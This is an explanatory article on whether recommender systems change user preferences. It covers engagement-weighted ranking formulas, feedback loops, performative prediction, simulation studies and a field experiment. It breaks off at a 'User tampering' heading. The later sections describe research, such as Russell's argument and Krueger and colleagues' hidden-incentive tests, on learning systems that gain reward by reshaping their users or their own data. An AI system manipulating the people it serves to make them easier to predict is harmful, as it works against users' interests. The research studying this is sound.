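# Do recommender systems shape user preferences rather than serve them? Information asymmetry and algorithmic opacity

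## What does a recommender system optimise, and what would count as shaping a preference?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. These systems pick the videos on YouTube's home page, the songs in a streaming service's playlists, the products an online shop shows beside the one a customer is viewing, and much of what people see in social media apps. Platforms need some way of choosing because the largest hold billions of items and a person gets through a few dozen in a sitting.

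Elaine Rich built Grundy, one of the earliest recommender systems, in 1979 to suggest books. Readers answered questions about themselves, and the program sorted them into types and suggested titles to match. Today's systems instead rely mostly on recorded behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. These measured responses are called engagement. An algorithmic feed shows items that a recommender system selects and orders, while a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

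What people do on a feed depends partly on what it shows them, which supports the modest claim that recommendations change behaviour. Two further claims are that recommendations change preferences, and that they do so against the user's interest. People often move from the first claim to the others, but each needs its own evidence. A grocer who moves the oranges next to the door sells more of them without making anyone like oranges more. When someone comes to love opera because a flatmate kept playing it, their preferences have changed, but not against their interest.

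### One request to a feed

Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed the usual design from company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A model that needs little computing power then cuts the remaining pool to about 500 candidates, a more computationally intensive model scores and ranks those, and a last pass adjusts the order, for instance so that one news story does not fill the whole screen. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) lists the same stages and describes the output as the items "most advantageous to a platform's goals", which may or may not match the user's.

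X (formerly Twitter) publishes the code for its "For You" feed, so a request can be traced step by step. According to X (2026), opening the feed starts two searches. One collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches everyone else's posts with a pair of neural networks, called a "two-tower" model. One network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each post, and posts whose numbers are close to the user's become candidates. Meta (2023) described this method for Instagram's Explore page and explained that closeness reflects predicted engagement, such as a like, because engineers train the two networks to predict it. So engagement helps determine which posts become candidates before any are ranked.

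JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the code that X released in August 2026, reports that this version of the system gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35. It selects 15 extra because safety checks after the ranking will remove some.

The scoring comes in between. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, takes in the user's past likes, replies and so on together with the candidate posts. For each post it outputs the probability of each thing the user might do: like it, reply, repost it, open the photo, follow the author, but also mute, block or report. X listed fifteen such actions in May 2026, and JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the August code. The system then collapses them into one number per post:

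$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \times P(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the predicted probability that this user takes action $a$ on this post, and $w_a$ is the weight on that action. The probabilities come from data, but the company determines the weights, whether its staff set them by hand or set up a procedure that tunes them.

### Two posts and three sets of weights

Suppose a feed has two candidates for the top slot, a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's angry post about parking. The model predicts that this user will like the photo with probability 0.20, reply to it with probability 0.01 and mark it "not interested" with probability 0.001. For the parking post, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.01. These numbers and the weights below are invented.

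| Weights (like, reply, not interested) | Holiday photo | Parking post | Top of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 | 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17 | Photo |
| 1, 5, 0 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 | Parking post |
| 1, 5, −20 | 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23 | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | Photo |

The user and their predicted responses are the same in every row. With no penalty for "not interested", the order flips once a reply counts for more than three likes. If the penalty is large, a predicted chance of only one per cent of that response is enough to flip the order back.

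Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, listed real weights of this kind from X's August release: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link to share it elsewhere, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. On likes and replies alone, these weights would put the parking post first. With the penalty for "not interested" included, the photo scores 0.11 and the parking post −0.11. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not a running total of actions. X's developers added a comment to clarify this after many readers of the code concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the score without a huge weight.

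The order of these sums depends only on the ratios between weights, so a change in a single weight is easy to misread. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, notes by a user called Mick on the release of early December 2026, reports that the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The weight on a like had meanwhile risen from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty shrank slightly when measured in likes, from about 86 to about 79.

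After computing the weighted sum, X's August code multiplied the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75. It also lowered the scores of repeated posts by the same author, reducing the second to 62.5% of its score and the third to about 44%. Thorburn and colleagues found similar adjustments across the industry, including penalties for likely low-quality news, and concluded that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. But engagement is still the core of the score on every large platform for which they found public information.

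The formula covers only the next step. A system trained to maximise only the response to the next item or list is called a myopic recommender. Engineers can instead train a long-horizon recommender, which maximises the sum of responses over many future interactions, often by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). *PrefRec* (2022) learns a reward from comparisons between users' past behaviour, then trains the recommender on that reward to raise long-term engagement. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a ranker that predicts one response at a time can still be tuned for a long-term goal. Thorburn and colleagues report that Google and LinkedIn have used algorithms to choose ranking weights that raise some overriding measure, such as retention (the share of users who keep coming back).

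### Why engagement stands in for preference

A preference is a person's disposition to favour some items over others. Nobody can observe it directly, so a platform has to infer it from what the person says they want when asked (a stated preference) or from their behaviour.

Behavioural data is easy to collect, because every user produces it with every scroll and nobody has to fill in a form. It also does well on the measure engineers usually care about, which is how accurately a system predicts behaviour. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the industry has largely dropped systems that drew on users' ratings, because they predicted behaviour less well. That is a sensible engineering decision, but it doesn't show that clicks are better than ratings at identifying what people want, since records of behaviour have an obvious advantage in predicting behaviour.

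The justification for inferring what users want from their clicks comes from economics. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces it to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed treating a choice of one option over another as evidence of a preference for it, an approach economists call revealed preference. The inference requires that the chooser know the options and that the choice reflect what they favour on the whole, rather than a slip or a compulsion. Choices must also be consistent, so someone who takes tea when coffee is on offer should not take coffee the next time both are on offer. A person whose tastes have changed will break that rule, but the choices alone do not show whether the person's tastes changed or the person was simply inconsistent.

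All of this holds less well for a feed, where the user chooses only from what the recommender has selected out of thousands of items, most of which the user never sees. Much engagement also doesn't express favour. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) note that people reply because a post made them angry, click because a headline left something out, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. They conclude that engagement carries some information about value, and that some kinds carry more than others, an explicit like more than a click. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) is similarly cautious, defining engagement as behavioural data that people *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else.

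The choice of which responses to count therefore matters, and it changes. In 2023 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noticed that Twitter's newly published formula seemed to leave out dwell time, the time a user lingers over a post. He approved, arguing that rewarding dwell time promotes posts people can't help staring at. By August 2026 X's formula did include it, at 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds of predicted viewing counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. That October Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company was developing models to better predict how long users will view a post and whether they will finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing a long article is arguably better evidence of interest than liking it, though it could also show that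 the article kept the reader in suspense.

Engagement can be a poor stand-in for preference even when nobody is angry or tempted. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) mathematically models users who repeatedly either take the best item on a recommended list or walk away, and a system that learns about them from those choices. Optimising for engagement in this setting can greatly reduce users' utility, the economist's term for how good an outcome is for someone by their own standards. For example, a count of accepted items gives a mildly pleasant film the same credit as one the user will remember for years. The paper proposes listing some items with a small chance of being a great match alongside the popular ones. In the model, users then find more of what they love, and engagement barely falls. So a system that optimises for engagement may serve users badly without having changed what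 they want.

### Four ways to end up watching cooking videos

A woman who never watches cooking videos finds a ten-minute one on making dumplings in her feed and watches it. Three months later she watches cooking videos most evenings. The platform's records show the number she watches rising, and at least four different things could have caused the increase.

A user who enjoys a recommended item might have liked that sort of thing all along and never come across it. In that case, the recommendation made the item easier to find without changing her taste, just as a link from her sister would have done.

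Perhaps the recommendation informed her. She had assumed that cooking videos were for people with big kitchens and free afternoons, but being offered this one, with its title and ten-minute running time, suggested otherwise. In that case, her belief about the item changed. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated this effect from mere exposure on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They randomised which films the site recommended to each user and asked users what they believed about films they had not yet seen. Recommendations raised viewing by more than exposure could explain, and users' changed beliefs accounted for the viewing. The experiment is good evidence that the two effects are real and distinct.

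Her temporary state may have changed instead. She watches one clip after another at eleven at night, when she is tired and a little hungry, but doesn't miss them on holiday. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) treats most preferences as dependent on context, including activity, company and mood, and a recommender that has detected the late-night pattern may be catering to a mood or prolonging it. A habit lasts longer than a mood but depends on a cue. If she stops watching the videos when she starts charging her phone in the kitchen, watching them was probably a habit.

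Or she has come to care about cooking. She now chooses a programme on knife skills over the football highlights she used to favour when both are familiar to her and equally easy to find, and she does so as readily when rested on a Sunday morning as late at night. Of the four, only this is a preference shift in the strict sense, which is a lasting change in what a person favours rather than in what reaches them or what they know.

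The four often lead to one another. Exposure leads to knowledge, an evening's mood becomes a routine, and routines can grow into tastes. They also look the same in the platform's data, because in each case she watches more cooking and is then recommended more of it. Engineers call this cycle, in which recommendations change behaviour and the changed behaviour trains the next recommendations, a feedback loop. To identify a preference shift, someone would have to offer her the same choice away from the feed, with good descriptions of both options, some weeks after the recommendations had stopped.

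A change in a user's preferences does not by itself show that the recommender caused it, because people's tastes change anyway. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) simulates users whose preferences drift on their own, most of them towards one cluster of content. Some recommendation policies drive the same users to a different cluster, where engagement is higher. A policy's effect is the difference between the preferences users end up with and those they would have had without it. Higher engagement does not make the new preferences better for users, because engagement and value are different quantities, both in the simulation and outside it. Whether a shift counts as manipulation is a separate question, since the user may welcome the change.

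### Preferences made on the spot

For many choices, psychologists doubt that people have an existing preference that a recommender could serve or change, although the discussion so far has assumed one. The classic demonstration uses two bets, one that will probably pay a little and one that will occasionally pay a lot. Many people choose the safer bet, yet many of those same people put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had started with a settled ranking, the form of the question should not have reversed it. The usual explanation is that people construct many of their preferences when they choose, using whatever the situation makes salient, including their own past behaviour. *Recognising the importance of preference change* describes preference and behaviour as causing each other, so that people act on what they like and also come to like what they have been doing.

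This applies especially to feeds. Most people have firm views about whether they eat meat, but nobody has a ranking of ten thousand clips they have never seen. The woman may start wanting to watch the dumpling video only when she sees its thumbnail among the other items on the screen, all of which the recommender picked. If so, the platform cannot defend itself by saying that it only gives people what they already want, because she wanted nothing in particular until the feed loaded. Asking her what she wants does not solve the problem, since she may also construct her answer to a survey question on the spot.

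Critics must also give up the idea of an authentic original taste that the feed has displaced. Preferences can still shift, though, because a preference is a disposition, and someone who makes up her mind afresh every evening can still be consistently disposed towards certain choices. If she used to pick cooking on one evening in ten and now picks it on six in ten, from comparable menus and in comparable moods, her disposition has changed, whatever went on in her head each time. The relevant comparison is therefore between the dispositions people develop under one feed and those they would develop under another, such as a chronological one.

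### Who can see what

Information asymmetry means that one party to an exchange knows relevant things the other does not. A platform can show two groups of users different versions of its feed and compare what they do, but a user sees only one feed and has nothing to compare it with.

A system is opaque when people need to understand its workings or effects but cannot. A recommender system can be opaque to the company that runs it as well as to the public, since engineers may know all of its code and still not know how a year of recommendations affected users' tastes.

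Publication has made X's feed only partly transparent. Anyone can now read that a reply weighs more than a like. But X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most of the rules of thumb from the system, leaving the transformer to work out relevance from each user's history. The reasons why the model expects a particular user to reply to a particular post lie in its learned parameters. The system's interpretability is therefore low, meaning that it is hard for a person to understand why the trained model gives the output it gives. An explainer from Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes recommender models in general as poorly understood by the public and by the policymakers who are supposed to oversee them.

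*Auf GitHub*, by Pensler, reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, presented the August 2026 release as an invitation to outsiders to audit the ranking code. An audit is a test of a system by someone other than the team that built it, with or without inside access, and reading code is a limited form of audit. When Twitter first published its code in 2023, Narayanan pointed out that the company had withheld the trained models and the data behind them to protect users' privacy, so nobody outside could work out why a particular tweet had reached a particular person. The code showed that paying subscribers had their scores multiplied by between two and four, but not how many more people saw their tweets as a result, which depends on how users react and how the system reacts to them in turn. "Only Twitter knows," Narayanan wrote, "provided they've A/B tested it", meaning provided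 the company had run the experiment. The 2026 release goes further on moderation. According to Antipov, it includes code for filtering posts and for rating spam and abuse, much of which Twitter had held back in 2023. For experiments, though, it supplies synthetic data and scaled-down configurations in place of X's real users. Narayanan argued that researchers can understand the loop between users and algorithm only through extensive study and experiment, and put some hope in the auditing requirements of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that sets duties for online platforms, with extra duties for the largest ones.

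## How can recommendations change behaviour when nobody intends it?

Engineers train a myopic recommender only to get the user's next response, so its objective doesn't reward changing the user. It can still do so through a feedback loop, in which each new version of the model learns from responses to the items the previous version ranked highest. Those records contain no evidence of how the user would have reacted to the other items, because the user never saw them.

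Suppose a user, Nadia, has a 0.5 chance of clicking a video on topic A and the same chance of clicking one on topic B. The system starts with equal estimates for the two topics and happens to show her A first. She clicks, so the system raises its estimate for A above its estimate for B and shows her A again. Suppose A stays ahead from then on, and each further showing raises her chance of clicking A by 0.01, perhaps because she is getting to know the presenters. After 20 further showings, her chance of clicking A is 0.50 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.70, while her chance of clicking B is still 0.50.

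Nadia had no favourite when the system first ranked A above B, so the ranking was wrong about her. Twenty showings later it is right because of its own effect on her. If she had happened to see B first and clicked it, she would have ended up just as keen on B. The extra 0.20 could be knowledge, habit or a new taste, and the example does not specify which.

### Predictions that alter their own outcome

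Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that forecasts an empty road, which leads drivers to fill it. They class content recommendations as potentially self-fulfilling, like the bank's forecast.

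Machine learning normally assumes that data come from some fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which the model has no power to change. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that results from putting a model with parameters $\theta$ into use. The model's expected error after deployment is then

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

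where $z$ is one observation, such as a user's history and whether the user clicked, and $\ell$ measures how far off the model was. Because $\theta$ appears twice, there are two ways to make the error small. A model can fit people's current behaviour more closely, or it can shift their behaviour towards something easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering.

Ordinary retraining does only the learning on purpose. Each round takes the data that the last model produced, treats them as fixed and finds the best fit:

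$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Recommendations can change behaviour as a side effect of predicting it. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their formula also applies to clicks. Suppose users click 70% of friends' posts when the feed favours nobody, and that using a prediction adds to this rate a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A model trained on neutral data predicts 70%. Once it is running, the real rate rises by a fifth of 20 points, to 74%. The retrained model predicts 74%, which brings the real rate to 74.8%, and with further retraining both settle at 75%.

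At 75% the model is what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. An engineer who checked it against fresh data would find nothing wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the new data never gives a reason to change the model. In the same example, the model with the lowest error after deployment would predict 83%, although the real click rate would then be only about 77%. Overestimating lowers the model's error because it pushes the click rate further above 50%, which makes clicks easier to predict. Repeated retraining does not lead to that model, though optimising a recommender over a long horizon might favour something like it.

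Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable point if behaviour responds weakly enough to changes in the model and the error function is suitably curved. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of algorithms that update continually as data arrive, regardless of how behaviour responds to the model. Stability may therefore be common, but it is compatible with any amount of influence on users. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ describes only how the data change when the model does, so it does not distinguish a user who clicks more because a post sits higher on the screen from one who has acquired a new taste.

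### Two users with the same log

Suppose a second user, Tom, has always clicked videos on topic A with probability 0.6 and always will. As with the first user, the system shows him A first, he clicks, and it then shows him 20 more videos on A and none on B.

| Expected clicks on A | Showings 1–10 | Showings 11–20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, whose chance rises from 0.50 | 5.45 | 6.45 | 11.9 |
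| Tom, whose chance stays at 0.60 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The number of clicks in ten showings typically varies by chance by about one and a half either way, which is more than any difference in the table. So the platform cannot tell from these logs that its recommendations changed Nadia but not Tom. Tom might also click B nine times in ten if he saw it, but neither log contains any data on B.

Averaging over a million users like Nadia would make the upward trend unmistakable. But the same trend would appear if the system had become better at choosing among videos on topic A, or if the videos had improved.

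Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review when analysts can use logs to estimate how predictions affect behaviour. The platform has to record each prediction alongside the user's response, so that analysts can treat the prediction as a possible cause of the click. Making some predictions at random helps greatly, because users with the same history then receive different predictions. Without randomisation, the method still works in some cases, such as when the system can output only a few distinct values. It is no longer guaranteed to work when predictions are a smooth, fixed function of the user's history, because the history and the prediction then always vary together. Even a successful analysis measures only an effect on clicks, which may change without any change in taste.

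### What the models assume about users

Researchers have mostly studied the loop by simulation, which requires a rule for how users behave and, if their tastes can change, a second rule for how those tastes change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes two ways to get the second rule. Researchers can borrow it from existing theories, such as models of how people influence each other's opinions, or learn it from data. Learning it from ordinary logs runs into the problem of Nadia and Tom. The borrowed rules are plausible guesses, and the simulation results depend heavily on them.

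In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, each user picked one item based on what they knew of their own tastes and how high the system had ranked it. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that ranked items by how much each user would enjoy them. They measured how much each user's history overlapped with that of the most similar user. Users with similar tastes should end up with some of the same items, so the researchers used the overlap under the ideal recommender as the baseline.

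When the simulated recommender was trained only once, overlap between users' histories rose slightly above the baseline and then fell back to it. When it was retrained at every step, overlap kept growing, with no benefit to users. Users whose histories converged the most generally benefited least from the system. The simulation held preferences fixed, so a platform's users may behave more and more alike even if the platform hasn't changed anyone's taste.

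*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening to simulate two years of monthly retraining with eight recommenders. The paradox is that, in some earlier studies, recommenders made each person's consumption more varied but the population's less varied. The simulated users pick from the recommended list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise choose for themselves.

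In the final states, users with higher adoption rates had spread their consumption more evenly, slightly so on Amazon and markedly on Last.fm. But across the population, Amazon purchases became more concentrated. Under one algorithm, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, where 0 means all items sell equally and values near 1 mean a few items take nearly all sales. On Last.fm, concentration across the population changed little.

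The individual half of the paradox disappears when one follows the same users, whose consumption at any given adoption rate became less even as the months passed. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop, but they report the decline for all adoption rates, and their simulations include a rate of zero, where users ignore recommendations entirely. The rule for independent choice, which draws 40% of a user's options from the user's own past favourites and another 40% from bestsellers, can apparently produce the decline alone.

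Other models let tastes change. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues model a user's interest in an item as rising with each click and falling each time the user sees the item and passes it over. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item that keeps being shown goes to an extreme, either fascination or aversion. This happens even if the system recommends at random, but more slowly. In their simulations, interest reached an extreme fastest when the recommender had perfect information about the user, and took longer when the algorithm used some showings for exploration. They propose steadily adding new items so that no single item returns forever.

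Under this rule Nadia would be as likely to lose interest in topic A as to gain it, because at a click probability of 0.5 the gains and losses balance. Her interest rose in the worked example only because the example assumed that every showing increases it. The proof that interest stays extreme also assumes that keen users become keener on average, which doesn't hold for people who tire of a topic.

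Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's taste as a direction in a space of item attributes. Items the user likes pull the taste towards them and items the user dislikes push it away, in proportion to the strength of the feeling. For example, suppose a user's initial liking for an item is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the model's step size, which sets how easily the user's taste changes, is 0.1. By their formula, the liking rises to 0.81 after 20 showings and 0.99 after 40. In this model, a recommender can do very well by repeatedly showing almost any item the user mildly likes, so high engagement is poor evidence that it has learned what the user initially preferred.

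If many users start with tastes near the same item, their tastes all converge on it, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. They then ask how a recommender could avoid changing tastes. Repeatedly recommending the closest available item fails because it pulls the user's taste toward that item. A random mixture of items chosen to balance around the original taste can hold it roughly steady, provided the catalogue is rich enough and users become less impressionable over time. They also give conditions for working out a user's original taste from later reactions. That inference is possible in their model, but not from Nadia's log, because the model already specifies how tastes change.

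De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, treat users, recommender and creators as one coupled system, the way an engineer would treat a boiler and its thermostat. Their simplest example gives each user an opinion $x$ between 0 and 1, which drifts towards whatever the feed shows:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\, r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the stance of the recommended item and $\alpha$ is how strongly it influences the user. The recommender shows items with stance 1 to users whose opinion is above 0.5 and items with stance 0 to everyone else. With $\alpha = 0.1$, two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten steps. Adding some random content keeps opinions away from the extremes but lowers engagement. The drop in engagement follows from the assumption that people engage more with what they agree with, and De Pasquale and colleagues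 acknowledge that people also engage with things that enrage them.

The last two models make different assumptions about how people react to content they dislike. In the control-theory example, their opinions shift slightly towards it, so variety moderates them. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, users move away from it, and the earlier work it builds on found that a population of such users splits into two camps even when everyone sees the same randomly chosen content. Whether a more varied feed would moderate people or divide them therefore depends on human psychology, and the modeller assumes an answer before running the simulation.

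### A field experiment with a sleep reminder

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign of short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform set up the campaign as a randomised experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed the results. From 29 April to 6 May, the system raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and stopped for each user once a clip had appeared. The analysis compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

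About 18% of the treated group received a reminder in their feeds, against 2% of the control group. That week, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Both figures cover everyone assigned to treatment, most of whom never received a reminder. The increase in total use faded after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

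Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. They argue that the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and so rarely showed it to them, which left it little evidence to correct the estimate. When the reminders led these users to watch celebrity videos, the system updated its estimate, and their feeds stayed different after the boost ended. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9% relative to its previous level and the share going to anime rose by 2.5%, while the share going to books fell by 2.4%. The categories that gained most tended to be ones that had already appeared alongside celebrity videos in celebrity fans' feeds. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change.

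The experiment shows that the campaign raised use and altered feeds. The explanation is an inference, because nobody directly observed the system's original mistake. Treated users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended in nearly every category, including those unrelated to celebrities. The system may have become better at matching content to users across categories, or the celebrities may have made people like the app more, a possibility Luo and colleagues say they cannot fully exclude. Their theory predicts the largest corrections among users who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

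If the explanation is right, these users resembled Tom more than Nadia. They already had an interest that the system had rarely tested, and their behaviour changed when the campaign tested it, without any change in taste. The better match still may not have been good for them. Much of the extra viewing took place during the hours when they were being shown clips with advice to go to sleep, and the study did not measure well-being.

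### The loop through creators

Ranking also affects the people who make content. De Pasquale and colleagues work through a case with 210 users, of whom 200 prefer a mainstream creator and 10 prefer a niche one. A recommender that gives everyone their favourite sends the niche creator under 5% of the traffic. If creators tend to quit when they get less than 10%, the niche creator probably leaves, and the best remaining option for the ten users is worth 0.2 to them instead of 0.9. They end up worse off even though each recommendation was the best available when the system made it. A guaranteed minimum of exposure would keep the niche creator, but it would also force the system to promote a third creator whom nobody much likes. Tying the guarantee to how much users value each creator's work avoids this problem.

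Creators who stay can adapt. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what everyone can see. The article is a commentary and presents no new data, but it identifies a limit of experiments that compare users on two different feeds. Both feeds select from the same posts. If years of engagement ranking have made those posts angrier or less accurate, both groups see the result, so comparing them doesn't reveal the change. Clementson concludes that weak short-term effects on individual beliefs can coexist with serious damage to the supply of information. To test this, researchers would need to follow what creators post before and after a change in ranking, or compare groups of creators who work under different rules.

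## Would a system trained to maximise engagement learn to change its users?

Feedback loops can change users as a side effect of predicting them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a stronger claim: systems trained to maximise clicks learn to change their users, because changed users click more. The way to maximise clicks, he wrote, "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show people what they already like clicking on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. zdgroff (2021) quoted the passage in a post on an effective altruism forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, and asked whether anyone had evidence that this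 was already happening.

The argument needs four premises:

1. The system maximises clicks over time, not only on the next item.
2. Its recommendations can change what a user favours.
3. Users whose choices are easier to predict click more.
4. Training is effective enough to find the recommendations that produce such users.

Russell described the objective as click-through, the probability that the user clicks on the items presented, without specifying a time span. A myopic recommender can maximise that probability without considering later clicks. Computing's *Social media*, a trade-press article on his later BBC Reith Lectures, describes the objective as keeping the user on the platform for as long as possible. That objective rewards changes to users that increase their time on the platform later.

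Making a user's clicks more predictable can raise engagement. Suppose Ana clicks posts about politics and posts about sport with probability 0.5 each, while Ben clicks politics with probability 0.9 and sport with probability 0.1. They click equally often on an even mix of the two. A recommender with accurate estimates of these probabilities can get an average of 0.9 clicks per post from Ben by showing him only politics, but no selection gets more than 0.5 from Ana. Changing Ana's tastes to match Ben's would therefore raise engagement. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a user who never clicks is also perfectly predictable.

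### Ten rounds with two items

Suppose a recommender shows one of two items in each of ten rounds. The user clicks item A with probability 0.5 throughout. Item B starts at 0.4, but each showing raises the user's probability of clicking it by 0.1, up to 0.9.

| Expected clicks | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 each | 5.0 |
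| Always show B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 each | 7.5 |

A myopic recommender picks A because 0.5 is more than 0.4. It never shows B, so B stays at 0.4 and the recommender keeps picking A. A long-horizon recommender picks B, which gets a tenth of a click less in the first round but more later. The two totals are equal after three rounds, and B is ahead from the fourth.

The choice also depends on how much later clicks count. Engineers usually multiply future rewards by a discount factor, so a click tomorrow counts for less than a click today. If each round counts half as much as the one before, A has a slightly higher total even over ten rounds.

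B could be a series of guitar lessons that the user enjoys more as they improve, or a conspiracy theorist's channel, and the recommender's calculation would be the same. The recommender doesn't need to represent the user's mind, only data in which people who saw B repeatedly later clicked it more. A myopic system might also reach the same result by accident, as in Nadia's case, if it showed B twice.

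### Incentives that a change of training reveals

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigates when a supposedly myopic learner will pursue long-term gains anyway. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in a system's data caused by its own outputs. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing its users' interests or by changing who uses it. For example, a news feed that drives away readers with varied tastes becomes more accurate without changing anyone's interests.

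In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given unlimited capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. In the ten-round example, the incentive to show B is present for both recommenders but hidden for the myopic one.

Krueger and colleagues built two very small tests for hidden incentives. In one, the learner guesses two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each if only the current round matters. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other in the next round. The learner can therefore make its later task easier by making a larger error now.

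The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now but raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages zero points per round, while one that always defects averages minus half a point. A properly myopic learner should still defect, because it considers only the current round's points.

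Ordinary myopic learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still trained only on immediate results, but those that happened to act in ways that improved their future results scored better later and were copied more often. Many learners now failed, particularly in large populations with frequent replacement.

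One learner failed without any such outer loop. It used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, and gave future rewards a weight of zero. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It rarely changed its move, so most of its cooperative rounds followed other cooperative rounds and benefited from them. Cooperation therefore looked rewarding in its data.

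Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article always raised the user's interest in its topic, and a poor match made users of that type less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, and users' interests changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only when accuracy exceeded 60%, and below that users' interests changed less than with ordinary training. This suggests that only fairly capable systems respond to the incentive to change users.

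Companies also run outer loops. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), on ranking at Instagram, describes an automatic tuner that sets the weights on predicted responses. It also lists new versions with their effects on sessions and daily active users. A company that keeps the versions that bring people back selects for long-term effects. This selection is probably weaker than in the experiments. As Krueger and colleagues point out, population-based training copies everything a successful model has learned, whereas most tuning methods adjust only a few settings.

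### User tampering

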